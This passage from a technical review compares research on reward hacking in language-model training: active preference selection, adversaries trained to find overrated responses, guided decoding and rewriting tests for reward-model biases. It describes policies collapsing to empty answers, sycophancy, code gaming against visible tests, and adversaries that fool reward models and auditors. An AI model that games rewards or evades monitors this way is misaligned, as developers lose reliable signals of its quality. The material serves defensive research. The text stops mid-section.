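Active selection had its best result on general ability, which Oh and colleagues measured by the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness on random pairs, lost 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa. With active selection, it gained 0.1 points with Beaver and lost 0.4 with DeBERTa.

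Losses that large can accompany a high win rate. In one Gemma-2B experiment with Beaver, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty and the win rate was above 70%. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since an empty response can't be harmful.

It is much less certain that active selection generally prevents collapse. The average losses for Gemma-2B have standard deviations of 14 to 16 points, which suggests that one or two of the three runs collapsed and the rest did not. For example, changes of 0, 0 and −30 would give an average of −10 and a standard deviation of 17. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random selection and in three with active selection. One of those three was Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, where accuracy did not fall that much with random selection. With so few runs,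 chance could easily explain the difference.

If the effect is real, it may plausibly arise because active selection trains the policy more gently, since DPO makes weaker updates on wide-margin pairs when the policy and the judge usually agree on them. This could explain both the lower win rates with GPT-5 and the smaller number of collapses. A developer could test this by comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model. If the explanation is right, random pairs with a lower learning rate should give similar protection against collapse with far less computation.

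### Why the results disagree

The variety of the candidates explains part of the disagreement. Most of the gain in ActiveUltraFeedback disappeared when its pool contained only the larger half of the models. Oh and colleagues had only one policy's responses to choose from. But Asghari and colleagues also chose from one policy's responses and report large gains from selection, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

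Asghari and colleagues' acquisition rule measures disagreement between heads, which tends to fall as labels settle a question. The entropy-and-margin rule does not measure epistemic uncertainty. High entropy can mean that a prompt has many good answers, and a wide margin can mean that the policy has already learned the preference. This rule's failure is therefore weak evidence against ensemble-based rules.

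The training method also affects how much the policy improves from each label. A reward model can apply what it learned from one label to thousands of unlabelled responses, and Asghari and colleagues train their policy on such responses after every batch. DPO updates the policy only on the labelled pairs. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, and their best attempt was only somewhat better than offline training.

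Changing only the judge can change the ranking, as the counts for Beaver and the GPT-5 models show. A weak judge can also hide a difference. With DeBERTa judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 98% of the time after random selection and 97% after active selection, which left almost no room for improvement. Both policies also lost some general ability, so a selection rule that reached such a win rate sooner might only have led to reward hacking sooner.

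Experiments also measure different outcomes. Dwaracherla and colleagues counted the labels needed to reach a given win rate, while Oh and colleagues compared win rates after a fixed amount of training. A rule can save many labels and still show no advantage at the end. In Muldrew and colleagues' review task, selecting by margin alone was 6 points ahead of random selection at 256 labels but only 2 points ahead at 768. The difference in measures doesn't explain why active selection finished behind random selection in most of Oh and colleagues' tests. The choice of rule and the use of DPO are more likely causes, but confirming this would require testing an ensemble rule and the entropy-and-margin rule in the same experiment, with and without a reward model.

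### When saved labels pay for the computation

Oh and colleagues timed each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating on an Nvidia H200 processor. A cycle took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, or 20.2 times as long. They consider the extra time hard to justify, but whether it matters depends on how much a label costs.

Let $c$ be the price of a label, $g$ the ordinary computing cost per label and $s$ the extra cost of selection. If active selection reaches the same quality with a fraction $q$ fewer labels, it saves money when

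$$q > \frac{s}{c+g+s}$$

Suppose the processor costs $4 an hour. The extra 172 seconds then cost 19 cents per cycle. If a cycle collects 64 labels, which fits the batch size and the 10,000 comparisons in each dataset, selection adds 0.3 cents to each label. Oh and colleagues list the times as seconds per query, however, and if a query is a single label, selection adds the full 19 cents. The table shows the smallest saving that would pay for selection in each case, using made-up label prices:

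| Source of the label | Price | Break-even saving, 64 labels per cycle | Break-even saving, 1 label per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 0.01 cents | 92% | 95% |
| Language model judge | 0.1 cents | 72% | 95% |
| Annotator | 50 cents | 0.6% | 27% |
| Expert | $10 | 0.03% | 1.9% |

With 64 labels per cycle, 10,000 labels from annotators would cost $5,000, and selection would add about $30. If selection reduced the number of labels by a tenth, it would save about $500, so the factor of 20.2 is a poor argument against active selection for human labels. The better argument is that Oh and colleagues found no reliable improvement, and selection isn't worth $30 if it saves no labels. When a cheap judge supplies the labels, a developer can usually label more random pairs instead.

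The overhead also depends on the selection rule. Asghari and colleagues' online run generates 16 responses per prompt even with random selection, and their ensemble adds well under 5% to the parameter count. Their rule therefore adds far less overhead to each cycle than one that generates hundreds of responses and discards most of them.

Saving labels is worth more for language models than it was for the short clips that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips. The researchers noted that computation already cost about as much as the feedback, and they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels any further. Reading two long answers and checking their facts takes a person much longer.

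### What human annotators might change

All of these comparisons with random selection used simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues also employed people, but ran the random control only with simulated labels. The closest evidence comes from existing human labels, and it is mixed. Active selection reduced the number of labels Melo and colleagues needed, but it did worse than random selection when Liu and colleagues used it to choose only the comparisons. In both experiments, the selection rule could choose only from responses that people had already judged, so neither tested selection from a changing policy.

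Live annotators may also work at an uneven pace. In most of Christiano and colleagues' Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers suggest this may be due to human error, inconsistency between contractors, or bursts of labelling that concentrate the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. Such bursts are a particular problem for an online rule, because its choices are up to date only if the labels arrive while the policy is training.

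Pairs that a rule selects may also take longer to judge. An annotator can compare two answers that both say "positive" at a glance, but might need to do research to compare two different explanations of a tax rule. If annotators are paid by the hour, each selected label would then cost more. If the selected pairs take 50% longer on average, using a third fewer labels saves no annotator time.

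## Training an adversary to find overrated responses

An adversary is a model trained to generate responses that a reward model overrates. Developers use it to find these failures before the policy learns to exploit them.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed an early version of this approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but didn't test it. They observed that a learning system is in effect the opponent of its reward function, because the system gains from any error that raises its score, while the reward function is fixed. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations that the learning system rates highly and a person rates low. They added that this agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks.

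### ReQueST: synthesizing behaviour for people to label

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a working system for simple simulated tasks. It uses a model of the environment to generate trajectories (sequences of states and actions), so no agent has to carry them out. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four small networks learns to predict the labels.

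ReQueST searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the environment model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. The search runs four times per round, with a different $J$ each time:

- Disagreement between the networks, to find labels that would change their predictions.
- High predicted reward, to find behaviour that the reward model overrates.
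- Low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states.
- Distance from the trajectories that already have labels.

The search for high predicted reward is closest to the 2016 proposal. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. The first examples contained neutral positions at the lower left and good positions farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model wrongly predicted that positions beyond the goal in the same direction were also good. ReQueST therefore had the user label the upper right corner. The user labelled it neutral, which corrected the reward model before any agent acted on the mistake.

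The main result comes from the same map, where the agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The alternatives, which labelled only what an agent did in the training environment, learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This test suited ReQueST very well because it could query any position on the map, and Reddy and colleagues describe the setup as a sanity check. When the agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. It did better than them in a car-racing game with matching conditions, but there the search for low reward contributed most. On the map, leaving out the search for high reward did not worsen performance. All the users were simulated,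 so the experiments don't show how well people can judge invented behaviour.

### How Adv-RM trains its adversary

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, bring the idea to language models with a method called Adv-RM. They consider it too expensive and difficult to have people judge responses during the search, so they use a second reward model instead. Call the target's score $R_1$ and the second model's score $R_2$, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary starts as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model and trains as follows:

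1. For each prompt $x$, set a minimum score $T(x)$, the target's average score for the starting model's responses.
2. Have the adversary write a response.
3. If $R_1$ is above $T(x)$, give the adversary a reward of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Otherwise, give it $R_1$ minus a large constant.
4. Update the adversary by reinforcement learning and repeat.
5. From all the responses it wrote, keep those that beat the minimum score and whose $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

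If the values for ordinary responses followed a bell curve, only 2.5% of them would pass the last filter.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10, the minimum score is 0 and the constant is 25:

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - R_2$ | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Copy of the prompt | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Rude refusal | −0.5 | −4.0 | 3.5 | −25.5 |

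An adversary that maximized the difference between the scores would write the rude refusal, which is useless because the target already rates it below average. The minimum score rules out the refusal, but the plain difference would then favour the excellent answer, which both models score as good, though to different degrees. Giving $R_2$ ten times the weight leads the adversary to copy the prompt, which the target does overrate.

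Bukharin and colleagues tested each part in a simulation where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average while its gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. The success rate fell to 73% without the filter, to 16% with equal weights and to 0% without the minimum score.

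The full method succeeded on every test prompt, while a policy trained against the target for three times as long as was useful succeeded on 1.3% of them. That policy's responses were often still good, with quirks such as too much formatting. Ordinary over-optimization, at least with this much training, rarely produces responses as bad as the adversary's.

### When disagreement means that a response is bad

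Disagreement between reward models measures epistemic uncertainty, not quality. In the same simulation, disagreement had a correlation with gold reward of −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the adversary's.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write each score as the response's true quality $q$ plus that model's own error, so that $R_1 = q + e_1$ and $R_2 = q + e_2$. Then

$$R_1 - R_2 = e_1 - e_2$$

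and the quality cancels. Among ordinary responses, a large difference shows that at least one model is wrong, but the response could be good or bad.

The adversary's responses are different because it selected them for a high $R_1$ and a low $R_2$. If the target gives them all about the same score $k$, the difference is $k - q - e_2$, which falls by one point for each point that quality rises. If quality also varies as much as the second model's errors, its correlation with the difference is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71. Real target scores vary, so the close match with −0.70 is partly luck.

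Some developers train the policy pessimistically by subtracting the disagreement from its reward. Bukharin and colleagues argue that this may mostly add noise, because the policy's responses are ordinary for much of training. They use only extreme disagreement, and only to find new training examples.

With a weight of 10, though, the adversary's objective depends almost entirely on the second model's score, so "disagreement" describes it poorly. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses, $R_1 - 10R_2$ has a correlation of −0.998 with $R_2$. The adversary therefore looks for responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates extremely low, and its findings are only as reliable as the second model's ratings.

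### Failures in leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were among the best on RewardBench. Four people compared about 50 of the adversary's pairs for each target, without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models judged a larger set. An attack succeeded if the judge preferred the response that the target scored lower:

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
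|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

According to human judgements, over-optimized policies succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time, and attacks that replaced words with synonyms succeeded about as often.

The 24% is far too low to result from sampling error. The language models had to prefer the same response in both orders, so inconsistent judgments count against the attack. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that the adversary can fool the judges as well as the target. This is plausible for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. A judge that misses the gibberish would make the same mistake. A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone to check this audit would have thrown out most of the failures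 that people confirmed.

The other two targets had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to unpunctuated text. Spotting these faults takes no expertise, so a developer could easily write a test for each one, but only after learning that it exists.

The attacks on Skywork transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. This is partly a result of the method, because the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model served as the second model in the attacks on the other two, so the adversary was trained to get low scores from it. These results are therefore weak evidence that different reward models have different faults.

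### Retraining the reward model

To repair the target, Bukharin and colleagues pair each bad response with one of the starting model's better responses and mark the better one as preferred. They rely on the attack's high success rate instead of having anyone check these labels, although at 79% about one pair in five would have no clear winner or the wrong response marked as preferred. They add the pairs to the original dataset, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

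About 1,000 added comparisons gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfits when it sees too many of the adversary's responses, because they are too alike. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded and policies had almost stopped improving.

The benefit was mainly stability. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. But in the simulation, the policy's highest gold reward rose only a little, so a developer who already knows when to stop training would gain much less than one who doesn't.

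The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, where the overall score rose from 83.29 to 83.99. Scores rose by 2.9 points on difficult chat comparisons and 1.3 on reasoning, but fell slightly on easy chat and safety. One would expect this if the retraining corrected errors on responses that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 processors. An ordinary run takes 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the two rounds would add about $900, which would buy 1,800 human comparisons at 50 cents each. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test whether collecting that many labels on the highest-scoring responses of an over-optimized policy would help as much.

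A reward model that withstands this attack after two rounds may still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training against one kind of attack often gives little protection from others. They point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models against standard attacks, such as swapping words or inserting unrelated sentences. In their experiments, training reward models against several kinds of attack at once reduced reward hacking and produced better policies.

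### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM's main weakness is that it misses responses that both reward models overrate. Suppose both models score a flattering answer at 1 although its true quality is −1. With $\lambda = 10$, the adversary's reward is $1 - 10 = -9$ for flattery and 20.5 for copying the prompt. Training therefore steers the adversary away from the error that the two models share.

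Amodei and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2016, when they warned that some bad behaviours may affect several reward functions in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes this mathematically by splitting the judges' errors into a part that differs between them and a part they share. Disagreement reveals the first part, and averaging the judges cancels it. The shared part remains after averaging and causes no disagreement.

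Experiments with ensembles show the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members can share similar error patterns. Members that differed from the start of pretraining helped more than members that differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned school mathematics from the combined judgement of several models. Its accuracy improved at first and then fell, while the reward from the ensemble kept rising.

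In Adv-RM's simulation, the two reward models trained on the same data and differed only in the random seed that set its order, so they probably shared many errors. The attack still succeeded on every test prompt. Both can be true because the success rate is the share of the adversary's responses that were bad, and it doesn't measure how many of the target's faults the adversary missed.

A second model built on a different base model and trained on different data should share fewer errors with the target. People can also look for shared errors directly by judging the responses with the highest predicted reward, whether or not the models disagree, as in ReQueST. Training the adversary requires far too many judgements for people to make, but they could label a sample of the responses it produces.

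### Adversaries without a second reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared Adv-RM with other defences on three known kinds of reward hacking. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting the visible tests instead of solving the problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

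| Training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the new adversary's data | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Adversarial reward auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM was only 2.2 points better than a plain ensemble on sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues attribute this small gain to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. That fits the theory, though they didn't measure how often the two models made the same mistake. The blind spot is only partial, since Adv-RM still removed about 60% of the sycophancy that PPO had added.

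Their own method replaces the second reward model with an auditor, a small classifier that reads the target's internal activations. An adversary tries to get high scores without the auditor noticing, and the auditor learns from the adversary's output. To decide which responses to treat as exploits, the method computes

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the adversarial response's lead in score over the preferred response, divided by the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. $C$ is the cosine between the direction in the activations from the rejected response to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected response to the adversarial one. If the rejected, preferred and adversarial responses score 1, 2 and 4, then $G$ is 2. $S$ is only 0.2 if $C = 0.9$, where the adversarial response looks like more of what people liked, but 1.5 if $C = 0.25$, where it has gained its score in some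 other way.

A truly better answer of a new kind could also have a high $S$, so the auditor may learn to penalize original answers, though in the tests it mostly didn't. During policy training, the method multiplies each reward by a power of the auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine. Among responses with equally high scores, genuine ones kept 78% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%.

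Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on their adversary's responses. Retraining worked better than Adv-RM but worse than the auditor, which they explain by saying that retraining is a one-time fix, while the auditor monitors the policy continuously. But they freeze the auditor before policy training begins, so a policy could in principle learn to evade it too. The auditor may instead do better because it uses the activations, which contain information that the final score leaves out.

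Another way to avoid shared errors is to deliberately create responses that are known to be bad. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does this for models that check reasoning one step at a time. The adversary is trained to turn correct steps into incorrect ones that the checker still accepts. Knowing which steps are correct replaces the second reward model, so the method only works for tasks where someone can establish what is correct.

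Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, scramble the adversary's output into meaningless text, then train the adversary on the target's score alone. Their main target, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, while gibberish from the two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the model rewards particular patterns that an optimizer can find, rather than all nonsense. However, the adversary trained without a KL penalty, and an ordinary policy that starts from fluent text might never get near these patterns.

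Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, address this question of relevance by testing the policy and the reward model together. A language model writes prompts that disguise a harmful request, along with a harmful and a safe response to each. The outcome determines what needs repair:

| Policy gives a harmful response | Reward model scores harm highly | What to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Reward model |
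| Yes | No | Policy |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

The last row is the most urgent, because the policy already behaves badly and further training would reinforce that behaviour. Liang and colleagues retrain the reward model first, since a policy trained on the faulty one would learn the same behaviour again. They report that this made a 1.7-billion-parameter model much safer without reducing its general ability. A language model judged safety in both the search and the final test, so both would have missed any harm it fails to detect.

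## Finding failures by guided decoding and rewriting

Guided decoding finds failures by steering an ordinary policy toward responses that the reward model scores incorrectly. Unlike Adv-RM, it doesn't need to train an adversary by reinforcement learning first. Controlled rewriting edits finished responses and measures how their scores change.

### REFORM: steering a policy as it writes

Pathmanathan and Huang's guided-decoding method, REFORM, searches for good responses that score below the rejected one and bad responses that score above the preferred one.

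To find underrated good responses, REFORM starts with a policy trained to write good ones. At each step it takes the policy's $k$ most likely next tokens and picks the token $t$ that minimizes

$$r(x,[y_{<i},t]) - \alpha\log\pi(t\mid x,y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, and $r$ is the reward model's score for that text with $t$ added. The policy gives $t$ the probability $\pi$, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the search penalizes unlikely tokens. Suppose the policy is refusing a harmful request, has written "Sorry, I" and is choosing between three tokens, with $\alpha = 0.5$:

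| Next token | Policy's probability | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can't | 70% | 2.0 | 0.18 | 2.18 |
| won't | 20% | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| dont | 2% | 0.0 | 1.96 | 1.96 |

REFORM picks "won't" and repeats the calculation for the next token. Without the penalty, it would pick the misspelled "dont", which has the lowest reward.

To find overrated bad responses, REFORM uses a second policy trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, and now picks the token that maximizes $r + \alpha\log\pi$.

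The paper prints a plus sign in the first formula too, which would favour unlikely tokens. The published code favours likely tokens, but it uses a different calculation. It turns the negated rewards into probabilities, adds the policy's probabilities and samples a token from the result.

Scoring unfinished text is an approximation, because the reward model was trained on complete responses. It also takes a fair amount of compute, since a 200-token response with $k = 5$ requires 1,000 reward-model evaluations.

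### What the tests of REFORM found

Pathmanathan and Huang trained reward models on HH-RLHF and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and tested them on 512 held-out comparisons from each. To check whether a generated response was still good or bad, they had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5 and compared the rating with the original response's. They measured readability by how predictable the text was to GPT-2.

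The REFORM paper compares its method with two ways of prompting a language model. In the first, the model is told to change a response at random. In the second, called attribute prompting, the model is given two responses, their scores and an attribute that might explain the difference, and is told to rewrite one response along that attribute so that the order of the scores should flip. Both prompting methods found bad responses that scored too high, but they mostly failed to find good responses that scored too low. REFORM was clearly better at finding those good responses. Each method had only one attempt per example.

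REFORM's coverage of bad responses was weaker. This weakness matters for an audit aimed at reward hacking, because training pushes the policy toward bad responses that score too high. Raising $k$, the number of tokens considered at each step, to ten or more found more bad responses but made the text less readable, so the researchers kept $k$ at 5.

For retraining, REFORM creates variants of the 5% of comparisons with the lowest loss, which are the ones the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence. It is supposed to add only the variants that the reward model misjudges. But the enlarged datasets that Pathmanathan and Huang report are almost exactly 10% larger than the originals, as they would be if every variant of both kinds had passed this filter. Either the reported sizes are upper limits or the filter removed almost nothing.

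The researchers then had Llama 3 70B make responses wordier, or capitalize, repeat or misspell their harmful words, and tested the retrained reward models on the altered responses. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they had before retraining, though results for capitalization were slightly worse. The abstract of the 2026 conference version reports that robustness improved by an average of 35% to 45%. REFORM was also more robust than RRM, which makes the dataset eight times as large by reusing its existing responses.

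Ordinary accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. These drops are about three and nine comparisons out of 512, so they could be due to chance. However, the reward model has to be retrained from scratch. When the researchers only fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new comparisons, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

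### Does the policy guarantee the label?

REFORM labels a response as good because a good policy wrote it, but its search looks for the policy's lowest-scoring responses, which are the ones most likely to be bad.

Suppose 95% of the policy's responses are good, and the reward model gives low scores to 2% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 responses, 19 good ones and 40 bad ones get low scores. About two-thirds of the apparent failures are then correct judgements, and retraining on them would teach the reward model to make mistakes.

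In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The rejected answer, which suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins, scores 0.7. REFORM's supposedly better answer, a garbled refusal containing words such as "rabbbiath", scores −3.6. The refusal is safer, but many people would probably prefer the answer they can read. The harmfulness ratings don't reveal this problem because a garbled refusal is harmless.

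Some of the garbling may occur because the published code flattens the policy's probabilities before sampling. If the policy gave one token a probability of 99% and the reward model scored all five candidates equally, the code would pick that token only about 35% of the time under its default settings.

The good policy can also share the reward model's errors. Pathmanathan and Huang's method lets developers skip training a good policy and use the reward model itself to steer an ordinary model toward good responses. If that reward model scores flattery highly, the "good" policy will produce flattering responses. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could have people label the generated responses, which would fix most of these problems but add to the cost.

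### Changing one property at a time

Guided decoding finds individual failures but doesn't explain them. In controlled rewriting, a developer changes one suspected cause, such as length, confidence or a friendly style, keeps the substance the same, and compares the scores of the original and rewritten responses.

Comparing existing responses that differ in a property, such as friendliness, isn't enough to show that a reward model rewards that property. If the unfriendly responses in a dataset also have more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to reward friendliness.

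Rewriting can introduce the same confusion. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a reward model favours confidence, and a language model rewrites an answer about when the Berlin Wall fell:

| Version | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "I think it probaly fell in 1989." | 1.0 |
| Made confident | "It fell in 1989." | 1.8 |
| Made unsure again | "I think it probably fell in 1989." | 1.5 |

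The confident version scores 0.8 points higher than the original, but the rewrite also corrected a typo. The last two versions are both spelled correctly, and they differ by only 0.3 points. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.8 multiplies a response's odds in the optimal policy by about 3,000, and a gap of 0.3 multiplies them by about 20.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, turn this double rewrite into a general method. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that adds the property and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ for one that removes it. For a response without the property, the estimated effect is

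$$R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

For a response that has the property, the method removes it and then restores it. The average difference in reward over many responses estimates the property's effect. Rewriting can also have side effects that change the reward. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of HH-RLHF responses and then changed it back, the rewards did not return to their original distribution.

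The method is provably unbiased under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the property's effect without interacting with it. The Berlin Wall example breaks the first condition, because making the answer confident also shortens it and making it unsure lengthens it. If the reward model scores short answers higher, some of the 0.3 comes from length, and a second rewrite won't remove that part.

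Another control is to fit a separate term for changes that occur in all the rewrites, so that a habit of the rewriting model isn't mistaken for the property being studied. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this when it lengthens and shortens responses to find the pattern in a reward model's activations that represents length. It works from a fixed list of properties.

### Testing a fixed list

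Many changes don't require a language model. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench and checks whether reward models still prefer the better response. Some follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate natural noise, such as typos and paraphrases, and some apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts.

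Adding quotation marks might reasonably lower a response's score, so Wu and colleagues usually make the same kind of change to both responses and look only at which one scores higher. For a few transformations, including translation into Spanish and back, they also require an embedding similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new text. This is a weak safeguard because embeddings can miss small but important changes, such as a different drug dose.

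They tested ten leading reward models, and all of them lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. Among reward models of the ordinary scoring type, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations. In RewardBench's mathematics test, the correct answer always appears in a box and the incorrect one always follows a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score came from recognizing the format.

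Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On difficult chat comparisons, this cut the accuracy lost to transformations from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But only about half of that reduction came from better accuracy on the transformed comparisons, which rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The rest came from lower accuracy on the unchanged ones, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The penalty also helped with transformations that weren't in the training data.

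Questions with known answers allow a cleaner test, because a developer can change the style and check that the answer is still correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used such questions to test five reward models:

| Property | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct solutions averaged 171 or 477 words | The oldest model favoured long solutions, and several newer ones penalized them |
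| Confidence | Added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer had this prefix |
| Position | Moved the correct option | Results varied by 2% to 28% |
| User agreement | The user suggested a wrong answer | The models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time |

The last test used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. This separates agreement with the user from ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the answer might reasonably trust the user.

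The length results show that correcting one bias can create another. Developers curated the newer reward models' data to remove the bias toward long answers, and some of those models now score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who tested only whether longer answers scored higher would think the problem was solved.

Fein and colleagues reduced the length, confidence and position biases by removing a single direction from a reward model's activations. At worst, this lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The bias toward agreeing with users was harder to fix, because removing its direction also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right, or caused other problems.

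Most of these tests use questions with checkable answers, so the same biases could be larger or smaller in open-ended conversation. Fein and colleagues also didn't test how much of each bias a policy picks up during training.

### Searches that propose new biases

A fixed list misses any bias that nobody thought to include. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, train a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's choices:

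1. Give the explainer a prompt, a higher-scoring response and a lower-scoring one.
2. Have it propose behaviours that the reward model may be rewarding.
3. Add each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and check whether the reward rises.
4. Remove it from the higher-scoring response and check whether the reward falls.
5. Use DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

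GPT-4o supplies the explainer's first training examples. Requiring an explanation to pass both tests controls for some side effects of rewriting. For example, if the rewriting model always improves the grammar and the reward model gives higher scores to good grammar, the improved grammar helps an explanation pass the first test but makes the second harder to pass.

He and colleagues tested three explanations for each of 300 new response pairs. With FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as the target, this is how often they passed:

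| Source of explanation | Adding raised reward | Removing lowered reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute prompting | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| RewardExplainer before DPO | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| RewardExplainer after DPO | 65% | 59% | 48% |

The two RewardExplainer rows use a 4-billion-parameter explainer, which did worse than GPT-4o until it was trained on feedback from the reward model. Even after DPO, more than half of its explanations failed at least one test, so a developer should test each one before acting on it.

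The method used 50 response pairs to find six possible biases in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. Some were familiar, such as padding and assertive wording. Others were more specific, including repeating details from the user's prompt, mentioning related uses that nobody asked about, and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. An ordinary test for confidence could easily miss the last one, since the reward model seems to give higher scores to both assertive wording and numerical caveats.

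He and colleagues added such biases to rejected responses and retrained the reward model on the results. This raised the Mistral model's accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the biases accounts for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

Other methods search for failures without training an explainer. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), uses language models to repeatedly propose possible biases and test them. *BiasScope* (2026) applies a similar loop to language models that act as judges. It adds known biases to a dataset, asks the judge to explain its mistakes, and has a second model look for new biases in those explanations. It then adds each bias that passes a check to the list for the next round. This can find biases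 beyond the original list, but the check is essential because a judge's explanation of its mistake may not be the real reason for it.

### Choosing between the methods

None of the searches needs the reward model's weights, because they all work from its scores. They differ more in cost and in what a developer learns:

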